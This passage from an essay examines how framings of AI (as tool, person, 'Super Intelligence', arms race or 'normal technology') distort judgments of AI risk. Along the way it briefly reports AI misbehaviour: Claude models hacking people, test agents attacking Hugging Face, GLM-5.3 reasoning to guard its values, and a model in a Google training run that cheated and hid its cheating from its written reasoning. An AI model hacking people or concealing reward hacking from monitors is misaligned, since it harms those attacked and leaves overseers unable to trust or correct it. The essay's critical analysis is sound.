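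Companies can use a similar framing to play down a failure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic over a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models had hacked people. The company blamed "misconfiguration" and said the incidents weren't evidence of "misaligned goals". A badly configured test can explain how a system got the opportunity to hack someone, but not why it did so. Anthropic later walked back its position, and according to Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

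People who call AI a tool may still be right that it poses little danger now, since METR also considers the current risk of catastrophe low. But METR's main reason is that the models aren't capable enough, which could change with the next model. Someone who thinks a tool can never have goals of its own would see no reason to reconsider if models became more capable.

Nobody seems to have tested whether calling an AI system a tool makes people less likely to expect it to have unintended goals, though experiments have tested related ideas. For example, the 2020 study of AI art measured whom people held responsible when the system was called a tool.

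### AI as a person

People who describe AI as a person may attribute both goals and feelings to it. These should be judged separately, because language about goals often helps predict what a system will do. A chess player can plan moves by assuming that a program "wants" to protect its queen, but gains nothing by expecting the program to be sad when it loses the queen.

Experts on AI safety also use this language. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" lie behind serious misbehavior and how training produced them. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that future systems may have "drives and desires" that differ from those of the people overseeing them. Readers can easily take such words to imply human emotions, but alternatives like "a tendency to select actions that increase the score" are long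 and make it harder to see that the agents were working toward something.

The more serious mistake may be to trust a system because it seems kind. A warm and helpful manner is weaker evidence of good intentions in a chatbot than in a person, because a company trained the chatbot to act that way. For example, GLM-5.3's reasoning could remind people of a loyal employee protecting the firm's values. Højmark and Newman still consider that reasoning a concern, because it could protect bad values just as well.

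Langer and colleagues' participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most other terms, which is some evidence that a label affects how human AI seems. The difference in ratings comes close to failing the test that equivalent terms should produce equal judgments, although the terms weren't exact synonyms. The experiment didn't measure whether participants thought a more human-like system was more or less likely to deceive its developers.

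### "Super Intelligence" for all AI

The test of equal judgments suits the US government's new name, "Super Intelligence", better than any other framing here, because the new and old names share an official definition. If people who had read that definition still judged the technology more dangerous or more capable under the new name, the name would be distorting their judgment.

Most people haven't read the definition, though, so someone who hears that a federal office has bought "Super Intelligence" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it has bought a system that surpasses the best humans.

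The name "Super Intelligence" can make people too calm as well as too worried. METR found that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Using the government's term, a journalist could report this as "evaluators consider the risk from Super Intelligence low". Readers who knew only the older meaning would think METR had examined machines smarter than any human and found them safe. Someone who has learned that the term includes spam filters could also find a warning about superintelligence in the older sense absurd.

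No published experiment has tested the new name, so there is no evidence yet on how often people make either mistake. Its effect would also be easier to reduce than that of the other framings, because a speaker could remove most of the ambiguity with one sentence saying which systems they mean.

### An arms race

The arms race metaphor describes real competition among AI companies. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 and was about to join METR, argues that this competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Chinese companies keeping up with American ones, and presents this as an instance of the "race dynamics" that worry many people in the industry.

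The arms race metaphor misleads when it suggests that the rival is the only danger. In an arms race, each side fears what the other will do with its weapons. With misalignment, a country could also be harmed when its own AI system, or its rival's, does something neither government wanted. There is evidence of misbehavior from both American systems (the agents that attacked Hugging Face) and Chinese ones (GLM-5.3). People who think only of a race may overlook this shared danger and the reason it gives rivals to cooperate.

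Talk of a race can also suggest that nobody can slow down. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. This shows that some delay is possible despite competition, but it is weak evidence that a long pause would be possible, because a company can delay one stage of its work without giving up its position.

The race metaphor can support different policies, depending on what people are racing toward. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows others how to build AI responsibly. Mowshowitz's article also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". That makes staying ahead sound like a safety measure, which serves the interests of a company that wants to stay ahead. The claim could still be true, since rivals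 probably pay more attention to a leader than to a firm they don't see as a threat.

No experiment seems to have tested whether race language makes people forget about misalignment or think it impossible to slow down.

### "AI as normal technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should stop thinking of AI as something like a separate species. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society at the pace people and organizations can adapt to it, and that people can stay in control. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

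Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a "normal technology" is a substantive view as well as a framing. Unlike a picture of a Terminator, it includes several claims that people could check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organizations must redesign their work before they gain much from a new technology. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from it, because they first had to rearrange their factories around electric motors.

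Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that misalignment will lead to catastrophe. They argue that a company is unlikely to trust a system with important decisions before it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly misaligned system should fail early, while the stakes are low. They would rely on familiar protections, such as monitoring, limited access and automatic shutoffs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and favor policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict AI to a few companies.

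Some recent evidence fits their view. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly overall, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. METR's judgment that the current risk is low also fits. Even the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic look fairly normal, like airlines grounding planes after an accident to fix them.

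Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the comparison to electricity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's June report had found that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. If AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, the slow adoption of electricity in factories may be a poor guide to how quickly capabilities grow, though it could still be a good one to how quickly hospitals and banks use them.

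The evidence on misalignment also weakens the argument that bad systems will fail early and visibly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. In Google's training run, a model became less open about its cheating as it cheated more, so a company that relied on its written reasoning would have judged it more reliable than it was. Defenders of the normal technology view can answer that researchers discovered both problems, that the damage was far from catastrophic, and that better monitoring is the kind of protection they recommend. The disagreement is largely about whether monitoring will improve as fast as the models do.

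Informed people disagree about this, so the view isn't a distortion in itself. Whether the essay makes a reader's judgment more accurate depends on how dangerous advanced AI really is, as it does for the article that raised an estimate from 2% to 8%. The title is more of a problem when people see it without the essay. Someone who hears only that AI is "normal technology" may conclude that it is harmless or needs no special rules. But electricity, aircraft and medicines are all normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and governments have special rules for each of them. No experiment seems to have tested what people take the phrase to mean.
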